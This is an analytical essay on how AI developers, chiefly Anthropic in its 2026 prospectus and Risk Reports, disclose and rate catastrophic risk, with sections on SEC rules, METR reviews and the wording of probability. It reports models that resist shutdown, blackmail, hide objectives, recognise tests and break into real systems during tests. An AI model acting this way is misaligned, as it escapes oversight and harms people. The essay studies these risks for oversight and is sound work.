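Most of the relevant rules are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Item 105, on risk factors, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2021). The company must concisely explain how each risk affects it or the securities on offer, and must add a summary of no more than two pages if the discussion exceeds 15 pages (myctrl.tools, *17 CFR 229.105(b)*). The SEC amended the rule in 2020, hoping to reduce generic warnings and perhaps shorten the sections, the National Law Review reported. Anthropic's 93 pages suggest that fear of lawsuits has been the stronger influence.

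Item 303 requires managers to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. Under the SEC's guidance, managers first consider whether a known uncertainty is reasonably likely to happen. If they cannot rule that out, they must assume it will happen and disclose it, unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. "Reasonably likely" is a lower bar than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". Managers must judge the probability but need not publish a figure.

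The SEC has said that Basic's balancing test does not govern Item 303, which covers managers' discussion of the company's finances. A 1% chance of ruin might therefore be material under Basic but fall outside Item 303, and so fit more naturally in the risk factors. A possible pause in releases, like the one Amodei announced in November, does belong under Item 303, because managers know about it and can trace its effect on sales. Anthropic explained in the draft prospectus described by Hindustan Times that new models drive customers' usage and therefore the company's revenue.

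Item 407(h) requires a company to describe the extent of its directors' involvement in overseeing risk, for example through the full board or a committee, and how this affects the board's leadership structure. The description appears in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. It covers only the process, so directors do not have to reveal what they concluded about any particular danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already gives outsiders more detail about how risk information reaches the company's directors.

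None of these rules requires a company to state a probability. In Basic, the Supreme Court cited an advisory committee's warning to the SEC against reducing materiality to a rigid formula. Developers also have their own reasons to write only that a catastrophe "could" happen, without giving a number. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer that reported a 2% chance of catastrophe would have to justify that figure, and after a disaster the plaintiffs' lawyers would look for evidence that an employee had thought the chance was higher, such as 10%.

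### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic confidentially submitted the first draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing it on 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Risk factors fill 93 of the published version's 335 pages, or 28%, by Mint's count. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, they took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, and the description of the business took up 48. The published version groups the dangers of AI into misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026).

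The passage on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" attracted most of the headlines. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI poses such risks particularly if people misuse or weaponize it, or if systems replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan noted that Anthropic acknowledged this concern "within our organization" as well as among outside critics.

Anthropic was more specific about misuse. It wrote that people could use its models for malware, phishing, weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It said its safeguards might be out of date, someone might get around them, or staff might accidentally switch them off, and that its checks on customers' identities vary with how they get access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also described a case from September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's programming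 tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases.

Companies have a legal reason to include real cases in their risk warnings. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit has allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already happened. It allowed such suits against Alphabet in 2021, over a flaw that exposed Google+ users' personal data, and against Facebook in 2023, over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. What Anthropic warned of in its statement about disabled safeguards had also already happened, when it left bioweapon filters off for its contractors. Anthropic had disclosed that lapse in August, which would help it if an investor complained that the warning sounded hypothetical.

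On loss of control, Anthropic wrote that its models could "resist shutdown" and could use "blackmail" to persuade people to keep a model running or preserve its access, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Models could also do things that users never intended, such as getting into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's admission about the limits of its safety testing may be the most useful one for an investor. Models can show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise they are being tested, and this may change their behaviour. Anthropic wrote in the draft that evaluation awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the published version, it said that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to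 measure their alignment. An investor who accepts this has to give less weight to every reassuring test result, including those in a Risk Report.

Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. These flaws could be hard to find and correct, and progress might outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as the core of the business plan, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, investors are being asked to fund a process that the company also lists as a risk.

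Item 105 requires a company to explain how a risk affects the company or its securities, so Anthropic had to describe how each danger could harm the company. For example, The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that people might discover a model's unexpected abilities only after its release. The warning lists the expense of withdrawing or retraining the model among the possible results.

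| What could happen | How Anthropic connected it to the business | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve too quickly for adequate safety measures | More safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation | Mint |
| Anthropic fails to manage AI safety risks | Damage to its brand, finances and operating results | NDTV Profit |
| Another developer's model causes a serious incident | Public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry | Mint |
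| A model turns out to have unexpected abilities after release | Safety incidents, or the cost of withdrawing, retraining or changing it | The New Republic |
| Models cause harm for which victims sue | Liabilities that insurance may not cover | CBS News |

When Anthropic explains how each danger would affect its business, it mentions people outside the company mainly as plaintiffs, voters or customers. This framing follows from the rule, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers care about. It also means that investors cannot use these passages to rank the dangers by their harm to the world.

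Investors also lacked a good measure of how much Anthropic spends on reducing these risks. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", described its returns as unclear and said it competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff, but gave no amount. It said separately in September that safety work had used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and excludes salaries and the computing that serves customers. Converting it into an annual budget would also require knowing what the research computing cost.

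In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic filled in a table of contractual obligations that had been blank in every earlier version, with a total of $895.4 billion. The National Law Review reports that the total excluded an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). On the same day, Zinner reported, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company priced the shares eight days later, which gave buyers little time to work out what meeting the threshold meant.

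### What the other listed developers disclose

Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%, and they had to cover its rockets and satellites as well as xAI's models. Page counts are a rough guide, because a company can bury a serious warning in a long section or state it clearly in a short one. Still, the difference suggests that two companies that build frontier models can follow the same rule and choose to write very different amounts.

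The large technology companies have described AI risks more narrowly. Microsoft warned in its annual report for the year to June 2025 that flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful generated content could cause legal and reputational damage. Alphabet said in its report for 2024 that ethical, technical and legal problems with AI could hurt its brands and reduce demand. Meta stressed in its report for the same year that its AI projects might not succeed and could cause legal and reputational trouble. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reported that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction.

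Part of this restraint follows from Basic, under which the magnitude of an event depends on the whole of a company's activity. In 2024, advertising brought in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue and almost all of Meta's, so a faulty model that would be a crisis for Anthropic might be a minor expense for either of them. This reasoning doesn't hold for a catastrophe, because a liability large enough to ruin Anthropic could also seriously damage a bigger group. Some leaders of these groups took that possibility seriously. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

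Alphabet's shareholders can read about dangerous capabilities in Google DeepMind's safety framework, but they have to know it exists and look for it. A court would probably count the framework as part of the "total mix" of information available to investors. OpenAI's investors have no public filing to read because the company has postponed its listing.

### Candour, understatement or legal protection

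In September, before outsiders had seen Anthropic's prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a parody in which the company did not guarantee that its products wouldn't cause civilization to collapse. The real prospectus was more restrained in tone but fairly similar in substance. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was not an ordinary technology risk, because Anthropic wanted investors to pay for increasingly autonomous AI while admitting that its safety work might fall behind.

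The State of AI argues that the filing is more meaningful than Anthropic's earlier warnings of existential risk, which had done the company little harm and had helped its brand. In a prospectus, management makes a legal statement to investors about what could go wrong, and they can sue if it is misleading.

Investors mostly sue over risks that a company understated. After a disaster, shareholders often search for an earlier statement that allegedly played down its likelihood. *Event Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) examines this type of case. A company that described the disaster in its prospectus can cite that warning in its defense, and courts also give some protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

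SIFMA (2017), a trade group for banks and brokers, filed a brief with the Supreme Court in a dispute over Item 303. It argued that wider liability would push managers to hedge with "prophylactic disclosures", so investors would not learn what managers really think. SIFMA's members have an interest in fewer lawsuits, but its description fits much modern risk writing. The lawyers Gelfond, Wechsler and Cohen write in *Top 10 Practice Tips Risk Factor Disclosures* that investors rarely base a decision solely on the risk factors.

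Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is almost the opposite of what readers who found the filing alarming concluded. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an everyday problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

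The wording partly supports the view that the warnings are legal cover. Readers can't tell from "could" whether the writer means a chance of one in a thousand or one in four. If Amodei, the prospectus's chief signatory, believes his own estimate of the risk, 10% to 25%, the prospectus is milder than his view. But a company that wanted only legal cover could have written just that its safety tests might fail. Anthropic also explained why they might fail, which is awkward for a business that sells itself on safety. The famous sentence about humanity is probably the least informative part of the 93 pages, because anyone who follows the company had heard it before. The passages on concealed objectives and on models doing safety research give investors more to act on.

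### What shareholders can do with a warning

Investors in Anthropic can learn a lot from its prospectus, but they can change very little at the company. Its ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to the prospectus's cover, those matters include electing every director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. Even if every public shareholder voted the same way on the three seats filled this way, the founders could outvote them.

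Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Anthropic also has non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners, so even a large supplier that understands the technology may have little formal say. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed, as a risk factor, that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

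Founder control is common among frontier developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders have long held about half of its votes. Microsoft has a single class of shares, each with one vote, so its shareholders could in principle replace the board over a safety dispute.

More power for shareholders would not necessarily make a developer more cautious. After Amodei called in September for slower AI development, the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value in two days, as traders worried that companies would spend less on chips. Prices recovered once he and OpenAI's Sam Altman stressed that their companies would keep investing, helped by excitement over a new Meta product. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price, after months of publicity about existential risk. Investors in those weeks seem to have worried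 more about a slowdown than about the dangers that led Amodei to call for it. The arrangement that limits shareholders' power over Anthropic prevents them from forcing it either to be careful or to hurry.

Investors who think the risks are too high can do little except decline to buy the shares or sell those they own. Most earlier holders, including employees who may know more about the models, agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, with some exceptions, and the founders agreed not to sell for up to a year. People who save through index funds have even less choice. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and a fund that tracks the index would then have to buy the shares whatever its managers thought of the risk factors.

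Investors will have more influence when Anthropic next needs money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and a related private sale raised $107.3 billion, including the part that went to existing shareholders. Its commitments are several times larger, at $900.9 billion, and many run to 2045. Revenue may cover much of the gap. If it does not, lenders and new shareholders could ask for better evidence about safety before providing money, including the safety budget that was missing from the draft.

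## Rating risk in words and levels

Anthropic told investors what "could" happen, and in its Risk Reports it also judges how much danger remains, using words such as "low" and "very low". OpenAI publishes levels called High and Critical, and many companies score their risks on a coloured grid. "High" from one developer and "low" from another could both be right about the same model, because these labels are not all points on a single scale from safe to dangerous. A director might still read them as opposite answers to the same question.

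### Ratings, levels and scores

When Anthropic rates a danger "very low", it means the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. To reach that rating, its specialists have to judge what the model can do, who might misuse it, how well the filters work and how bad the outcome would be. The label does not include a probability and often does not indicate how confident the specialists were.

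A capability level describes only what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the points at which a model without added safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

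A developer can act on such a level without estimating how likely a disaster is. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI had rated the model Critical by December. A director can learn from that rating that Astra needs very strong safeguards, but not whether it has them.

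Anthropic's February report shows that levels and ratings can diverge. Its section on known chemical and biological weapons discusses both Claude Opus 4.6, which ran under stricter safeguards, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which ran under lighter ones, but gives a single rating for the whole risk category. Stricter safeguards can offset a model's greater capability, leaving about as much residual risk as a weaker model with lighter safeguards.

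A score in a risk matrix combines a grade for likelihood with a grade for impact, usually by multiplying them. Managers have to consider the two separately to produce a score, which they don't have to do when they use a word such as "low". But the score doesn't show the estimates behind each grade or the reasons for them, and people tend to treat it as a measurement.

### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

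Anthropic sorts catastrophic risks into threat models, which are accounts of how a particular kind of disaster could happen. Its February 2026 report had four. One is sabotage, in which an AI system with access to an organisation's computers tampers with them, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Another is automated research, which could upset the balance of power between countries or help a model with dangerous goals. The other two involve chemical and biological weapons. Individuals or small groups might use AI to obtain known weapons, and better-resourced teams might use it to create new ones and do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

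| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; Anthropic later restated this as low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

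Anthropic uses the scale less consistently than the table suggests, because "low" can mean either one step on the scale or the bottom of the scale in general. Three of its February ratings were some form of "very low", but just below them Anthropic wrote that risks were "low" for every threat model. This makes the ratings easy to misreport. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), later described automated research as staying at "low", although the February table had it at "very low".

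The main word in a rating can also stay the same while the company's view of the risk changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same phrase the following February. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models. Nobody outside the company could judge how much the risk had grown.

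In June, Anthropic mistakenly rated alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the technical document published with those models. A later section rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later. A reader who had seen only the uncorrected summary would have missed this increase, because the rating there was already "low".

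### Why the ratings moved

The August increase in the misalignment rating followed a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran one exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and ten of those runs led to autonomous action against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Of the 19 separate actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, which the institute was testing without its usual safeguards. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its rating.

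Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

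Anthropic wrote that its reasoning "likely still" supported a "very low" rating despite these incidents, The Next Web reported, and that it had raised the rating to "low" because it was less certain. In a later system card, it again gave "increased uncertainty" as the reason. Raising the rating was a sensible precaution, but a director who sees only "very low" become "low" can't tell whether the company now expects more harm or trusts its old estimate less. An increase in expected harm might justify withdrawing a model, while more testing might be enough to deal with the uncertainty.

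The rating for known weapons changed because Anthropic had been wrong about its own safeguards. Its bioweapon filters were off for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used the affected human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models to help train them. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of anything they would have caught, so no reviewer received a warning.

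Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take sustained contact. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered.

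The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic therefore restated its February rating as "low", and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. That is a good reason not to return to "very low" just because the filters are back on. The models' capability level stayed the same throughout, so a board that tracked only levels would have seen no change.

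On automated research, Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because the company's most concrete tests had become too easy to register improvements in its models. Anthropic could still see that its own research had become significantly faster, though it did not think the speed had doubled yet.

The rating for novel weapons stayed the same, but Anthropic changed the accompanying capability threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well indicate danger better, since a textbook can also provide significant help. But a director who was told only that no model had crossed the threshold would not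 learn that the threshold had changed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway, because the purpose of a threshold is to agree on a response in advance.

### The missing probabilities

When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk", but none of the overall ratings in the February or August report comes with a probability. On automated research, Anthropic writes in the August report that "we do not have consensus" on a specific likelihood, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

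The reports contain many other numbers. In August Anthropic described CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. An unreleased system called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would suggest that a model could fully replace its research staff. The score is a useful measure of capability, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe from it would take several more steps, for which the company has no agreed figures.

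Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes a check for training exercises that might teach a model to seek power. The company had no precise definition to judge the exercises by, so it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each one from 0 to 100. The scoring failed to run on a small minority, and none of the rest scored above 18. Since nobody has established how dangerous a score of 18 is, the scores can help staff decide which exercises to inspect first but can't support a claim about the probability of harm.

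The August argument about misalignment comes closest to a calculation. Anthropic divides the risk into parts and breaks each part into the same factors:

Risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then fills in the factors with words. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would deal with the resulting harm. Suppose one director takes this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment, with safeguards preventing 80% of the harm. Another takes it to mean 10% and 60%. The share of the possible harm that each should expect is:

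First director: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

Second director: 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

The second director's answer is 20 times larger, although both have read the same sentences in a reasonable way.

Ratings in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating with four narrower claims, two of which it rates "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The claims draw on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, the details of its training and its tests of the finished models. Several separate reasons can justify a stronger rating than any one alone, but they justify much less if they share a weakness, such as a model behaving well whenever it recognizes a test. The ratings don't show how much the claims depend on one another, which readers need to know.

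Mowshowitz found a plainer problem in Anthropic's ratings, which put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low" but the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that someone plants during training, at "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means more than "very low", the overall risk can't be "very low". The mismatch may arise because Anthropic treats engineered misalignment as a reason to limit its analysis to misalignment that arises by accident. If the ratings had been numbers, someone would probably have noticed the mismatch in a draft.

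### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's ratings in 2026. It accepted the conclusion each time and found fault with the case for it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) is the most detailed review. METR read an unredacted copy of the report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It then graded each claim on the quality of the information, the rigour of the reasoning and how far METR agreed. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found significant issues with the reasoning behind that conclusion. Of the eight routes to disaster Anthropic examined, METR agreed with the company's view of five and mostly agreed on the rest.

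METR's most important doubt was about whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic called this very unlikely, while METR marked itself "uncertain". Anthropic also argued that its tests had found no dangerous goals, but that result is weak evidence if the model could have hidden them. METR noted that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its employees to show that the model's abilities were limited, and had made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. It added that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

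METR agreed with the rating partly for its own reasons. It wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of the model had broken into a real system during a test in January. This doesn't contradict METR, which was writing about public use, but it shows that a record without incidents can partly reflect how hard anyone has looked for them.

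In May METR was harsher about the February section on automated research. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR criticized its sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument did not allow for the possibility that AI might speed up research considerably before it could take over the whole job. METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that the model had automated a field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

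The reviews of the August report were similar. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method in its October findings on misalignment but affirmed that the risk was low. In November, METR also accepted the "low" rating for automated research, despite its doubts about the early warning threshold.

This pattern is partly reassuring, because METR had its own evidence and could have disagreed. But a reviewer can easily agree with a word that has no defined range. If Anthropic had written "below 1 in 1,000", METR would have had to decide whether its evidence supported that figure, and it might have declined to. Mowshowitz thinks no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and he leans towards "medium" for misalignment. Nobody can show that he or Anthropic is wrong, because they may be using the words differently.

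### How people read "unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have studied this problem in experiments since the 1980s. Budescu and Thomas Wallsten found that people rank such phrases differently from one another, though each person's ranking tends to stay consistent over time. Someone who tests a report's wording only on themselves may therefore find it clear even if other readers interpret it differently.

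Their best-known experiments used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which officially defines its probability terms. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In a 2009 study, Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. Many answers fell outside the official ranges, even among volunteers who could consult the definitions. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated the chance of "very unlikely" events. The researchers later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found a similar pattern.

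People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, as Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed in 1986. Readers of a report on power cuts share a rough idea of how often power cuts happen. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so a director who already worries about them may read "low" quite differently from one who considers them far-fetched.

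These studies mostly tested members of the public, and specialists who work together may understand each other better. But Kent's colleagues were specialists, and they still disagreed about what such words meant. "Low risk" is also vaguer than "unlikely", because it depends on how bad the event would be as well as how likely it is. Directors with backgrounds in medicine, government and finance probably share less vocabulary than a team of analysts does.

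Official definitions help only if everyone uses the same ones. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, so they would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", but the IPCC would not. Neither scale was designed for extreme events. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, including both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a million chance. That difference matters greatly for a disaster that could kill millions of people.

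### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

Managers can turn the words into scores. They agree on what counts as a 1, 2 or 3 for likelihood and for impact, multiply the two scores and put the risks with the largest results at the top of the board's list. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained why this can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

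Suppose a company scores likelihood as 1 if it is below 10% and 2 if it is from 10% to 50%. It scores impact as 2 for a loss of $100 million to $1 billion and 3 for a larger loss. The two risks below are invented.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model causes a disaster | 9% (grade 1) | $50 billion (grade 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | $4.5 billion |
| A product fault leads to lawsuits | 12% (grade 2) | $200 million (grade 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | $24 million |

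The board would see the lawsuits first, although their expected loss is about 188 times smaller. The lawsuits' 12% chance is only slightly higher than the disaster's 9%, but the line between two grades falls between them, so the lawsuits' likelihood grade is twice as high. The loss from the disaster is 250 times larger but adds only one point. It would add the same point if it were $5 trillion, because the top grade has no upper limit.

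Cox showed that the problem gets worse when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. His example measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and grades anything above 0.5 as high and the rest as low. Two low grades make a hazard low risk, and one high and one low make it medium. The example also assumes that probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 then has a probability of 0.40, so the matrix rates it low, and the product of the two figures is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.10 has a probability of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, but the product is only 0.065. Under this assumption, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, where a manager would do better by tossing a coin.

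Scales can work better if each step in likelihood and in impact represents a tenfold increase. Managers can then add the two grades instead of multiplying them, and the total will roughly follow the expected loss. Two risks with the same total could still differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. The UK government's National Risk Register uses likelihood bands that grow about fivefold at each step, starting below 0.2%. But its top band for deaths begins just above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same grade as one that killed 2 billion.

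A matrix is still a reasonable way to sort a long list of everyday risks before anyone studies them properly. It also makes managers discuss likelihood and impact separately, and that discussion may be more useful than the score. The AI risks that most need a board's attention have a small, uncertain probability and a loss beyond the top of the scale, and the scores are least reliable for such risks. A company that uses a matrix should leave those risks out of it and report them separately.

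### The case for words

The best defence of Anthropic's wording is that a number would have been partly made up. If the company had put the risk of catastrophic misalignment at 0.3%, readers would have assumed someone had measured it. Senior staff had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the misalignment rating, according to Claude's review of that section. A single figure would have hidden that disagreement, and journalists would have repeated it without the reasons. Calling the risk "low" and explaining why the company was unsure was arguably a more honest account of what it knew.

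A written argument also lets critics challenge specific claims. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the team behind the 2025 pilot report defended a few dozen small claims, then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine routes to disaster, explaining why the evidence pointed to a low risk. METR could later accept some claims of this kind and question others. If Anthropic had provided only a percentage, METR could have said it looked too high or too low, but not which step had gone wrong.

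In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", The Next Web reported. Claude also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, as Claude acknowledged in the review, but a director could follow up its specific complaints.

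The facts reported alongside a rating can be more useful than the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the labels the least interesting part of the document and praises its accounts of incidents as specific claims that someone could prove false. A director who learns that a setting disabled both the filters and their logs knows what to ask about next, which a rating of "low" would not reveal.

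Most of these points favour giving reasons, which a company could do equally well alongside a number. Words also suit the people who write them, because a manager who writes "low" is hard to prove wrong later. A director who has to approve a decision might reasonably want a more definite estimate. In 1990 Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described the paradox that people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers.

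One compromise is to print a numerical range beside each phrase, in the sentence itself. In experiments by Budescu and his colleagues, this brought readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning and helped them distinguish the phrases. Sending readers to a separate table of definitions worked less well. Anthropic could print ranges beside "low" and "very low", making them as wide as its uncertainty requires. Directors would then know whether the August change meant the risk might be twice as high as before or a hundred times as high.

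## Estimating probability and severity in numbers

A numerical range beside "low" would help directors only if someone could work out the range. Engineers have made estimates of this kind for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and researchers have begun to adapt their method to AI. In a quantitative risk model, they divide the path to a disaster into stages, estimate each stage and combine the estimates. A board can compare the result with a limit it has set. For AI, though, the stages are so uncertain that one reasonable estimate can be many times larger than another.

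### A ransomware example

Modellers first choose a harm and define it narrowly enough to measure. The harm in this example is the total cost to victims, in a year, of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. All the figures in the example are invented.

The modellers then list what has to happen before anyone loses money. Criminal groups have to attempt attacks, some attempts have to succeed, and each success has to cost the victim something. Suppose that without AI there are 200 groups, each makes 2 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. AI makes the work easier, so with it there are 260 groups, each makes 3 attempts, and 8% succeed. The expected losses are:

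Without AI: 200 × 2 × 0.05 × $10 million = $200 million a year

With AI: 260 × 3 × 0.08 × $10 million = $624 million a year

There are 30% more groups, each makes 50% more attempts, and the success rate is 60% higher. None of these changes looks dramatic by itself, but multiplied together they more than triple the loss.

Modellers can take some of these figures from police records, insurance claims and security companies' reports. They can measure others in a trial, for example by comparing a team of testers that has an AI model with one that doesn't. When they have neither records nor trial results, they ask experts.

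If the estimates of the number of groups, the number of attempts and the success rate with AI are all twice as high as they should be, the true loss is one eighth of $624 million, or $78 million. If all three are half what they should be, the true loss is eight times $624 million, or about $5 billion. The low figure is below the $200 million loss without AI, so with errors this large it would be unclear whether AI makes ransomware worse.

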